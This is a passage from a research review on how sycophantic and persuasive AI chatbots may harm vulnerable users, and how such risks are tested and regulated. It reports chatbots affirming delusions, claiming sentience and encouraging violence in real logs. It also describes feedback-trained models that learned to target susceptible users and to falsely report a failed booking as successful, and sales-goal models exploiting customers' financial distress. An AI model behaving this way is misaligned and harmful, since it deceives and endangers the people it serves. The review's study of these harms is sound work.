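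Researchers can also use a log to see who introduced an idea. In a companion paper that Tech Policy Press quotes, Moore and other researchers conclude that users may start a delusion, but that "the chatbot acts as a flywheel that perpetuates the delusion over time". If that is right, asking only whether the chatbot caused the delusion misses the harm it may do by prolonging it. A belief that would have faded in a week may instead last for months, and much of the damage to someone's job or marriage may happen during that time.

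The 19 logs can't be used to estimate how often chatbot conversations lead to severe harm, because the participants or their families had reported harm and the researchers left out logs without evidence of delusions. They did not look at people who had equally long and flattering conversations and were unharmed. Flattery may be very dangerous if such people are rare, but it may do little by itself if they are common.

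UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a planned study with Stanford University that will compare patients' chat logs with their symptoms and treatment histories. This may show whether heavy chatbot use began before or after the first symptoms. Because all of these patients are mentally ill, researchers will probably learn more about how chatbots affect the course of an illness than about how often they start one.

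### The missing comparison group

To learn how many people chatbots harm, researchers need to know what would have happened to similar people without the chatbot, or with a different one. Comparing users with non-users of the same age, sex and psychiatric history would be better than counting cases, but people who choose to spend hours with a chatbot may be lonelier or sleep worse than those who don't, and medical records often don't mention loneliness or poor sleep.

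Researchers could also compare each person with themselves, as the Amsterdam group did with teenagers, and check whether the person used a chatbot more in the weeks before a crisis than in earlier weeks. But heavier use before a manic episode would not show whether the chatbot triggered the mania or early mania kept the person up talking to the chatbot.

Random assignment would solve both problems. No ethics committee would let researchers give vulnerable people a chatbot designed to feed delusions, but a company could randomly choose which users get a safer version first. It could then compare how many people in each group had a crisis over the next few months.

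If 25 in 100,000 people have a first episode each year, about six in 100,000 would have one during a three-month trial. The company would therefore need about seven million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference between the two versions. An academic researcher could not recruit that many, but the two groups together would make up less than 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

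Finding out who became ill would be harder. The company would need hospital records or follow-up interviews, and would have to obtain them without violating users' privacy. Counting troubling messages would not be enough, because a safer chatbot might change how much people confide in it without changing how many of them were ill.

### Is a chatbot that agrees with its user persuading them?

Many of these harms look different from a chatbot arguing for a candidate. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Sharma and colleagues found that the most common problem was Claude affirming what the user already thought, and that outright fabrication was rare. Anthropic stresses that users were "not being passively manipulated", since they asked for Claude's verdicts and usually accepted them. Claude does not seem to have been steering them toward a particular view.

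Whether this counts as persuasion depends partly on the definition. A reply that turns a suspicion into a certainty fits El-Sayed and colleagues' broad definition but not Simon's narrower one, which requires reasons that people can inspect. When a user describes a conspiracy against them and asks "am I crazy?", the reply "CONFIRMED" contains no reasons, so it is closer to manipulation, even if nobody intended it. Anthropic is right that users invite these replies, but reassurance can mislead even a person who asked for it.

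Other harms in the counts have less to do with persuasion. Someone who has Claude write a message to a former partner has mostly delegated a task, though Claude may influence the decision if it also insists that the relationship is over. OpenAI's figures on suicidal planning measure distress, and persuasion is involved only if the chatbot's replies make a person more or less likely to act. Emotional attachment could make someone more willing to believe the chatbot, but it is not itself a change of opinion.

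Affirmation is also easy to miss in a standard persuasion experiment, where researchers choose a position in advance and measure how far people move towards it. Suppose half the participants start at 30 on a 100-point scale of suspicion and half at 70. A chatbot that agrees with everyone moves the first group down to 20 and the second up to 80. The average stays at 50, so the average treatment effect is zero, even though everyone has moved ten points and the suspicious half have become more suspicious. To detect this, researchers would have to measure whether each person moved further in the direction they already leaned.

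## Why might harm concentrate in certain users and settings?

Harm from persuasive AI could concentrate because some people seek out false material, or because a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user whose beliefs are already drifting. Chatbots may also treat vulnerable users differently, and some people's decisions matter much more than others'. The evidence for these explanations is uneven. On social media, a small minority clearly sees most of the false material. In tests, most chatbots used a customer's distress to sell something when a company gave them a sales goal. It is less certain that a chatbot's agreement causes delusions, and the idea that chatbots could mislead powerful officials is still mostly conjecture.

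### People who look for false material

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues reviewed research on social media in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024). They concluded that the average person sees little false or inflammatory content and that a motivated fringe sees most of it.

| Material | Who saw most of it | Their share of all exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Links to dubious websites on Twitter, around the 2016 US election | 1% of users | 80% |
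| Tweets from Russian influence accounts | 1% of users | 70% |
| Extremist YouTube channels, late 2020 | 6.3% of users | 80% |
| Vaccine-sceptical content, 2016–2019 | Under 1% of Americans | 85% |

If 1% of users account for 80% of exposure, each of them sees almost 400 times as much as the average person in the other 99%. Budak and colleagues think user demand explains more of this concentration than algorithms do. On average, recommendations seem to push people towards moderate content and to offer extreme content mainly to those who have already looked for it.

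These figures have some weaknesses. Most of the studies classified whole websites instead of individual articles and typically missed what people saw inside apps. Most of the data come from the US and Western Europe. The figures also measure exposure, which doesn't establish harm because many of the heaviest consumers already held extreme views.

Other researchers think this picture understates how far misinformation spreads. Jennifer Allen and David Rand, in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away ‘Fake News’*, agree that outright fake news is rare and reaches few people, but argue that it causes only a small part of what people get wrong. In their research, misleading coverage of rare deaths after vaccination, much of it from reputable newspapers, increased Americans' reluctance to take a Covid vaccine nearly 50 times as much as content that fact-checkers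 had flagged as false. The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as misinformation. Misleading selections of true facts can reach almost everyone even when outright falsehoods are concentrated in a fringe.

Selection probably matters for chatbots too, but nobody has comparable figures, partly because Sharma and colleagues could not tell which Claude conversations came from the same user. Chatbots also remove a limit of social media, where someone with an unusual suspicion about a neighbour will find no articles about it. That person can discuss the suspicion with a chatbot for hours.

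### How agreement can feed on itself

Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to test whether this happens only to people who reason badly. The simulated user is an ideal Bayesian, meaning someone who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

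Suppose the user wants to know whether vaccines are safe, and in fact they are. The user starts out 50% sure. Each round of conversation then has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing it in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts. Because vaccines are safe, each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards safety and a 40% chance of pointing towards danger. The user and the chatbot both know how facts relate to the truth, but neither knows what the truth is.
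3. The chatbot reports one fact. An impartial chatbot picks one at random and reports it correctly. A sycophantic chatbot picks whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates their belief, assuming that the chatbot is impartial.

Each reported fact multiplies the odds of the side it supports by 1.5 (60 ÷ 40). One fact for danger moves an undecided user to 60% sure that vaccines are dangerous, and a second moves them to 69%. Once the user has heard 12 more facts for danger than for safety, they are over 99% sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

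The loop arises because each reply affects what the user says next. A user whose belief that vaccines are dangerous has just risen to 60% is more likely to say so, and the chatbot then replies with another fact on that side. The chatbot has no goal of convincing anyone. If it always agrees, half of the users end up sure that vaccines are dangerous and half that they are safe, so their average belief stays at 50%.

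Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. Spirals became significantly more common when only 10% of the chatbot's replies were sycophantic. A chatbot that made up facts at random, rather than to agree with the user, caused fewer spirals, so agreement adds to the harm done by false claims.

### Why true statements are not enough

An obvious remedy is to stop the chatbot from making things up. In the model this helps, but a sycophantic chatbot can still choose which true fact to report. When the user says that vaccines are dangerous, it can support them unless both of its facts point towards safety. The chance that it has a suitable fact is:

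1 − 0.6² = 64%

In the other 36% of rounds it has to report something that contradicts the user, which pulls some users back before they become certain. The model's settings imply the following results for users who start undecided, assuming the sycophantic chatbots never reply impartially and the conversation can go on indefinitely.

| Chatbot | Replies that support the false belief when the user states it | Users who become 99% sure of it |
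|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | Under 1% |
| Sycophantic, true facts only | 64% | About 15% |
| Sycophantic, may invent facts | 100% | 50% |

Requiring the chatbot to be truthful also protects users less when it has more facts to choose from. With ten facts per round instead of two, it could find a true fact supporting the user's view in 99% of rounds. A real chatbot has far more than ten facts about vaccines available, so the requirement may help less in practice than it does in the model.

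Warning users also helps only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. Spirals became much rarer, but they remained more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery was obvious and the user stopped trusting it. A warned user was more vulnerable to a sycophantic chatbot that told only the truth than to one that also made things up, probably because selective truths are harder to spot. Torres kept spiralling even after he came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him.

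The model shows that agreement could produce false certainty in someone who reasons well, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in real people. Its user never asks a doctor or a friend, never looks anything up elsewhere, and considers only one question with two possible answers. For many people, outside advice, other sources, or a wider range of questions and answers could stop agreement from reinforcing a false belief.

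### Testing the loop on real people

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a similar mechanism on 557 people. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to guess the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. In each of three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence and got another sequence from a chatbot. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, because it fits both the guess and the real rule. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 would show the guess is wrong.

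| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to confirm the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Told to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Gave random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had no instruction to flatter anyone, but it behaved much like the one told to confirm people's guesses. The sequences it gave fitted the real rule, so people became more confident in wrong answers without being told anything false. A fifth group used a chatbot that was told to praise people warmly but not which sequences to choose, and 11.8% of that group found the rule. The choice of sequences may therefore matter more than the praise.

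This is the best evidence that the loop can operate in real people, because the researchers assigned the chatbots at random. But the task took about five minutes, participants didn't care much about the answer, and a wrong guess about even numbers is very different from a delusion. People in the random-numbers group were also more likely to leave without giving a final confidence rating (16%, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), which makes the comparison of confidence less reliable.

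### What the delusional chat logs add

In the 19 chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, over 70% of the chatbots' messages had at least one mark of sycophancy. In 37.5% of the messages, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, for example by telling one user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". The first figure is not comparable with the sycophancy rates in the model, because it includes messages that merely summarised what the user had said.

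The logs also show behavior that the model leaves out. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person in some way, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise implied that it was sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply that it was sentient. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message. Romantic messages may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely to send them.

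Some of the danger was to other people. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in about a third of cases. One user wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed it had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back, then take revenge if he still wanted to.

The logs came only from reported cases of harm, so they cannot show whether these patterns are unusual, but they can show the order of events. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs to test whether a delusional message from the user or the chatbot made later delusional messages from either more likely. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot only echoed the user.

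The users influenced the chatbots strongly but briefly, while the chatbots' influence on the users was weaker but faded more slowly. The chatbots' influence on themselves mattered most. On average, a chatbot's earlier delusional messages roughly tripled the odds that its next message would be delusional. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, by contrast, the chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion. If Mehta and colleagues are right, a chatbot that flatters less could still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with its earlier messages.

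This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused anything. Lack of sleep, for example, could make a user's messages more delusional as the night went on, whatever the chatbot wrote. The labels were also unreliable, since human raters agreed with an AI model on only about two thirds of the user messages it had marked as delusional.

Studies of chatbots' replies also suggest that some kinds of conversation are riskier than others. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) tested Google's Gemini models with seven kinds of prompt and found the most severe sycophancy in the two that sought personal validation. In *Lost in Delusion* (2026), chatbots that had accepted a delusional user's premises several times in a row took fewer steps to protect the user. When the user was distressed but not delusional, chatbots that had done the same took slightly more protective steps. A safety test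 that covered only distress could therefore miss the problem.

### Can training on approval single out susceptible users?

So far the chatbot has treated everyone by the same rule, but it could also learn to treat people differently. Companies can train chatbots on users' ratings, such as a thumbs up, and different users prefer different replies. Suppose that 2% of users want encouragement to do something harmful and the rest want sound advice.

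| What the chatbot does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 70% | 40% | 69.4% |
| Encourages everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the 2% | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

In this made-up example, training for approval favours a chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and harms only the smaller one. Overall approval would rise by one point, so the company might reasonably think the chatbot had improved.

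In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed that a model can learn to direct harmful behaviour at the users who reward it. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users came to a chatbot therapist with problems such as a temptation to take drugs. When only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from cues in their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving the others appropriate advice. It still singled out the 2% when their background no longer described them as gullible.

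The usual precautions worked poorly. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as it had before training. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up to three quarters of it. Filtering out harmful conversations helped in some settings but backfired in one where the chatbot booked travel. There, the filtered model learned to talk users out of the trip, instead of falsely telling them that a failed booking had gone through, as the unfiltered model did.

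Those experiments are two years old and used another language model to play the users. They show what this kind of training can do, but they didn't measure its effects on real people. Sharma and colleagues found signs of the same incentive in users' ratings of Claude, but not in the preference model they tested. Nobody appears to have shown that a chatbot in public use learned from users' ratings to single out susceptible people.

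### Exploiting what customers disclose

Newer research shows that current models can also target vulnerable people because a company has given the models a sales goal. For *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619,600 replies from 15 models playing customer service assistants. In one of their 540 invented scenarios, an airline customer who is short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a sales goal, the model recommended the refund every time. With a hidden instruction to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher because money was tight.

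The researchers wrote two versions of each message, one in which the customer disclosed a problem such as money worries and one in which the customer said the opposite. They counted how often a reply used this information as a reason to accept the company's preferred option, and measured targeting as:

rise caused by the sales goal when the customer is vulnerable − rise caused by it when the customer is not

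Across nine open models, the difference was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. For the newest Gemini model, it was 21.6 and 19.4 points. Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the company's option and 12 exploited money worries or distress. But the models did not single out customers who had nobody to talk to, and the open models targeted customers who lacked knowledge slightly less than knowledgeable ones.

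Targeting also seems avoidable. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pushed the hidden goal in at most 2.1% of replies. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini pushed it more often, but was less likely to exploit a customer's finances when money was tight.

This is strong evidence about what models write, but Jiang and colleagues studied single replies and did not test whether anyone would follow the advice. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which real people did follow an AI's advice. When the AI advisers had a hidden objective, the odds that a person chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and people still rated the advisers as helpful. These results make it quite likely that a dishonest business could use a chatbot to exploit customers in financial trouble. We don't know how much real customers have lost this way.

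### When one success is enough

Harm from fraud can be concentrated because a scammer can profit from a few victims and ignore everyone who says no. Suppose a scammer uses chatbots to contact 10,000 people, and one in 2,000 sends $20,000. The scammer can expect five victims and has a 99% chance of getting at least one. The average loss is only $10 per person contacted, but the victims may have lost their savings.

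Someone who wants to influence a particular minister can't switch to an easier target if that minister is hard to persuade. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be about a 39% chance that at least one of 50 attempts would succeed. But a minister who has seen through the first few attempts will probably see through the rest, so the actual chance would probably be lower. Officials also have staff who can check a claim, although a minister who consults a chatbot in private may bypass them.

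Chandra and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may affect powerful people in particular, since their subordinates already tend to agree with them. They mention King Lear and the common explanation that surrounding yourself with yes-men makes you lose touch with reality. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and their simulated user has no subordinates. The public evidence about heads of government consists of reports that some use chatbots, such as those about President Trump that worried US lawmakers. These reports show an opportunity for harm, but not that a chatbot has changed a decision for the worse.

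### Do repetition and firm views make a difference?

If harm builds up through repeated conversations, people who have more conversations should change more. That did not happen in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, and the weekly surveys showed no visible increase even when many more people began to encounter the covert argument.

This counts against the idea that a few extra nudges make much difference. But participants averaged only two or three conversations that mentioned the policy, while some users in the logs Moore and colleagues studied exchanged tens of thousands of messages. The chatbot also argued against people's views, so it couldn't create the loop in which agreement strengthens a belief.

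The evidence on whether firm views protect people is mixed. Velez and colleagues found that covert argument had about the same small effect whatever the strength of a person's opinion. The open conversation may have moved people with strong opinions less, but this depended on how the researchers analysed the data. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, people who knew less about politics were the easiest to persuade, according to Scientific American. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* reports that the chatbots moved a candidate's opponents more than the candidate's supporters. Opposing a candidate therefore does not fully protect people from persuasion, but the result does not show that it makes them easier to persuade, because supporters had less room to move.

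Against a chatbot that agrees with everything, what matters is which way the user already leans. In the model by Chandra and colleagues, a stronger initial belief in the truth makes spirals less common. With a chatbot that always agrees and may invent facts, the settings imply these chances:

| How sure the user is of the truth at the start | Chance of becoming 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|
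| 88% | Under 0.1% |
| 69% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 31% | 90% |

The four users reason equally well and talk to the same chatbot, yet one is almost perfectly safe and another is very likely to spiral. Real people have other sources of information, so their risks should differ less. But a chatbot like this would still do most of its harm to people who already leaned towards a false belief, and the more firmly they held it, the more vulnerable they would be.

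## How should AI persuasion risk be tested and judged?

Randomised trials are good at detecting common effects but not rare harms, so medicine regulators use different methods for the two. Researchers and regulators have copied parts of this system for AI, including trials of persuasion, tests of how chatbots behave and, in Europe, deadlines for reporting deaths. They mostly still lack comparison groups.

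### How doctors found a vaccine's rare side effect

In August 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in infants. The trials had shown that it worked. Five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage, compared with one of about 4,600 given a placebo, but the difference was small enough that it could easily have been due to chance.

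Over the next year, doctors gave about 1.5 million doses. By July 1999, the national system that collects reports of suspected vaccine side effects had received 15 reports of the blockage, and health officials told doctors to stop using RotaShield while they investigated. Fifteen reports proved little, since some infants get blockages anyway and doctors had probably not reported every case, but it was suspicious that 12 of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose.

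Researchers then ran a case-control study, which takes people who were harmed and similar people who were not, and compares what happened to them beforehand. They compared 429 infants who had had the blockage with 1,763 who had not. The odds of having received a first dose 3 to 14 days earlier were about 22 times as high among the infants with a blockage. Experts eventually put the risk at roughly one in 10,000 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield, and the makers of the next two rotavirus vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants.

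The trials established the common benefit, the reports raised a suspicion, and the comparison group turned the suspicion into a rate.

A chatbot is harder to study than a vaccine. Every infant got the same vaccine on a recorded date, but chatbot users decide how much to use it, and the company may change the product every few months.

### Which evidence suits which harm?

| Feared harm | Evidence that could reveal it | What this evidence misses |
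|---|---|---|
| A small shift in many people's opinions | Randomised trials | How many people would meet the message in ordinary life |
| Widespread or covert exposure to persuasion | Field experiments, usage data, audits of chatbots' replies | Whether the exposure changes anyone |
| Rare illness, death or financial ruin | Incident reports and usage monitoring, then case-control studies | Harm that nobody records |
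| A bad decision by a powerful person | Records of what an official asked and did next | Any reliable rate, because there are so few cases |

Interpreting a trial requires knowing how often persuasive content reaches users. Velez and colleagues recommend that future tests measure this as well as how persuasive the content is. On their own service, 0.04% of conversations were about abortion and 0.3% about immigration, while 4.5% were about everyday money and work. A company with a hidden agenda on abortion would therefore have had about a hundredth as many natural opportunities to promote it as one with an agenda on everyday money and work, however persuasive its chatbot was.

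Exposure figures can also mislead, by making the same campaign look enormous or trivial. Facebook said that posts by Russian trolls had reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election. Those posts made up about 0.004% of what Americans saw in their news feeds, according to Reissman's (2024) article on the review by Budak and colleagues. Neither figure shows whether a few people saw most of the posts. Budak and colleagues recommend measuring exposure among extremist fringes directly, which also makes sense for chatbots.

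For rare harms, a case-control study needs far fewer people than a trial. For example, researchers could compare 500 patients with a first psychotic episode to 500 similar people without one, and check how many in each group had used a chatbot heavily before the patients' symptoms began.

| | Patients | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy chatbot use | 48 | 25 |
| No heavy chatbot use | 452 | 475 |

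They would then compare the odds of heavy use in the two groups:

(48 ÷ 452) ÷ (25 ÷ 475) ≈ 2.0

For a rare illness, an odds ratio of 2 means that heavy users become ill about twice as often as other people. A study of this size would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the researchers instead followed heavy users and other people for a year to see who became ill, they would need about 94,000 people in each group.

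A drawback of comparing patients with healthy people is that early psychosis may itself have led to the patients' heavy chatbot use. Patients who have read about AI psychosis may also remember their use differently from healthy people. Dated chat logs would help with the memory problem and partly with the question of which came first. The comparison group also has to come from the same population as the patients. If researchers recruited it through an online survey company, its members might use chatbots much more than the average person, which would hide a real risk.

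### Replaying conversations that went wrong

Reports and case-control studies can only begin once someone has come to harm. Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, describe a way to look for danger earlier, by testing how a chatbot responds in the middle of real conversations that ended badly. The test, published in August 2026, works as follows:

1. The researchers took chat logs from 18 people who had reported delusions and psychological harm, and cut them into stretches of up to 20 messages.
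2. They looked for stretches that clearly showed one of 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. After checking by hand, they kept 589.
3. They gave the model under test the real conversation up to one of the user's messages, and the model wrote the next reply.
4. Another model, GPT-5.1, scored the reply from 0 to 10 for the behaviour in question. The researchers counted replies that reached a cut-off.
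5. They threw the reply away, put the original chatbot's reply back and repeated the process with the user's next message.

The original chatbot was most often GPT-4o. The table shows how often some of the tested models behaved in each way, as a percentage of their replies in the stretches chosen for that behaviour.

| Model | Endorsed a delusion | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated violence |
|---|---|---|---|
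| Original chatbots in the logs | 85.4% | 28.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 36.7% | 30.0% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% | 14.9% |

The differences between companies are large, and newer models are not always safer. GPT-4o endorsed delusions twice as often as the older GPT-4 Turbo (18.5%), though the later GPT-5.4 almost never did. A model that avoids one danger also may not avoid another. A small Qwen model endorsed delusions in only 9.0% of its replies but discouraged self-harm in only 5.7%. Averaging all 16 behaviours into one score might have made this model look quite safe.

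Longer conversations led to worse replies. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages before the usual stretch of conversation, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of its replies, up from 30.0%. This could be partly because a longer history contains more bad replies to imitate. But even after the researchers allowed for these, 100 extra messages raised delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and lowered the discouragement of harm by about 4. A company that tests its chatbot only in short conversations will therefore probably overestimate how safe it is for the people who use it most.

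### Why a risky reply is not yet a harm

To get from DelusionEval to a number of people harmed, one would have to multiply three things:

conversations of this kind × share of replies that are risky × chance that a risky reply makes the outcome worse

The test measures only the model's replies. No user read the new ones, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.4's greater caution would have helped the 18 people or sent them to another chatbot. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30% of the relevant replies but never encouraged it.

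Even the second number may be too high or too low for ordinary use. A replay could make a model look worse than it is, because the user's next message always responds to the original chatbot. A cautious model might have ended the spiral at the third message, but the test puts it back into the conversation at the fourth as if it had agreed with everything.

However, GPT-4o endorsed delusions far less often in the test than the original chatbots had in the logs. The researchers expected some of this gap because they had picked stretches in which the original chatbot behaved badly. But the commercial products may also have had hidden instructions and memories of earlier conversations, which the test left out, so the test may make some models look safer than they are in real use.

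The evidence is also narrow, coming from 18 people who contributed between 3 and 99 stretches each. The scoring method matched human judgements about 78% of the time. The main comparisons between models still held when the researchers left out any one person. Moore and colleagues warn that a good score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

DelusionEval's closest equivalent in medicine is a laboratory test on cells, which can rule out a bad compound before anyone takes it but cannot predict how many patients will have side effects. A company could sensibly refuse to release a model that does worse on the test than its previous one. The newest models in the study date from spring 2026, so the test would have to be repeated for models released since.

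### Do the rules look at averages or severe cases?

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. EU lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026 and added bans on certain sexual imagery. Both manipulation bans kept their wording, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change.

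These bans mainly concern severe cases, since harm to one person can be enough. Under the European Commission's February 2025 *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, however, authorities should ask whether the technique would impair the decisions of an "average" individual in the group it targets.

"Average" here refers to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, not to an average treatment effect. The Commission borrowed the idea from consumer law, where authorities don't have to prove that a business misled any particular percentage of customers. If the manipulation is highly personalised or harms a vulnerable group, authorities may look at a specific person instead. A company therefore could not defend itself only by showing that its chatbot had almost no effect on most users.

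The company also need not have intended harm. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot encourages users to exercise hard without rest or water, which could cause some of them to have heart attacks. But there must be a plausible link between the technique and the harm, and companies are not responsible for harm from causes they could not reasonably foresee or control. In a case of psychosis, the two sides would probably argue about whether the user was already becoming ill.

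It is less clear how the bans apply to sycophancy. The Commission accepts that a system may learn deceptive techniques in training without anyone intending it, but it excludes ordinary persuasion and many accidental falsehoods from the bans. A user would not count as vulnerable under the second ban just for being lonely, because anyone can be lonely. The first ban might still apply.

Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can also sign a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which requires them to assess the risk of "harmful manipulation". The code defines this as strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting "large populations or high-stakes decision-makers". This definition covers small shifts in many people and large consequences from manipulating a few powerful people. It does not obviously cover an ordinary user whose chatbot agrees with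 a delusion, although the code lists public mental health among the other risks to consider.

The code's rules on incidents fill some of that gap. A company must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days. It must do so even if it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model contributed. It must also look for cases in news stories, police reports, social media and research, and report any patterns it finds, including near misses.

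This is the part of these rules most like the system that caught the problem with RotaShield. It could reveal a cluster of similar deaths, but it does not require anyone to find a comparison group. Also, a chatbot will appear more dangerous if its company looks harder for incidents than other companies do.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with expected harm at a severe scale. The threshold concerns a large total harm, and the company's main evidence comes from averages. Its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro used early results from experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Those experiments could detect a model that manipulates many people somewhat, but not one that seriously harms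 one user in 10,000. They also measure how often the model uses manipulative tactics, which a company can check before release whether or not the tactics work.

By contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and said it would deal with persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. The framework is for catastrophes, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. In October 2025, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for new models, alongside existing tests for suicide and self-harm. The company therefore considers severe individual cases, but separately from the framework under which it can hold back a dangerous model.

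Covert persuasion achieved little in the field experiment, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for not ranking mass political persuasion alongside biological weapons. That case does not cover harm that builds up one user at a time. A thousand severe cases a year might never look like a catastrophe, and they could go unnoticed for years if nobody counted them together.

### Why most alarms would be false

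Since only a few users come to severe harm, companies might try to find them and step in. Suppose that a chatbot has 100 million users and that 1,000 of them suffer severe harm each year. The company builds a screen that flags 0.1% of users, which is 100,000 people. Even if the screen catches every real case, it is right about only 1% of the people it flags:

1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1%

A more realistic screen might catch 600 of the 1,000 and miss the other 400. It would also raise 99,400 false alarms, so only 0.6% of its flags would be correct. This would not make it a badly designed screen, since it would correctly leave alone 99.9% of the users who were not in danger, but there are so many of these users that even a 0.1% error rate produces that many false alarms.

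Whether the false alarms matter depends on what the company does next. If it helps one in five of the people it correctly flags, it prevents 120 severe cases and puts about 830 users through the procedure for each one. That tradeoff seems good if the procedure is a slightly more careful reply with a helpline number, but it is terrible if the company suspends the account or calls the police, because a false alarm may then harm frightened or angry users.

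A second check could remove many false alarms. If it kept 80% of the true cases and only 2% of the others, the company would have 480 true cases and about 2,000 false ones, so about 19% of the remaining cases would be true. But the company would miss more than half of the 1,000 people. The second check would also presumably require someone, or another AI model, to read the private conversations of 100,000 people more closely.

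Privacy matters for safety too, because people who expect a company to read their messages may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts. Privacy also limits research, because the conversations that would be most informative about danger are often the hardest to share. For example, Moore and colleagues did not release the data for their tests with longer histories because they could not reliably remove identifying details from long conversations.

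### What would cautious chatbots take away?

Safeguards can also remove benefits, and some of the best-documented benefits come from persuasion itself. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 believers in conspiracy theories discussed their theory with a chatbot that argued against it using evidence. Their belief fell by about 20%. A review cited by Velez and colleagues found that such conversations reduced belief by 0.45 SD on average across nine trials. That is a larger effect than Velez and colleagues' own openly persuasive conversation had.

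A rule against AI persuasion might therefore prevent chatbots from correcting false beliefs, but how much correction it would prevent depends on why the conversations change people's beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this in *Just the Facts*, which reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers changed one feature at a time.

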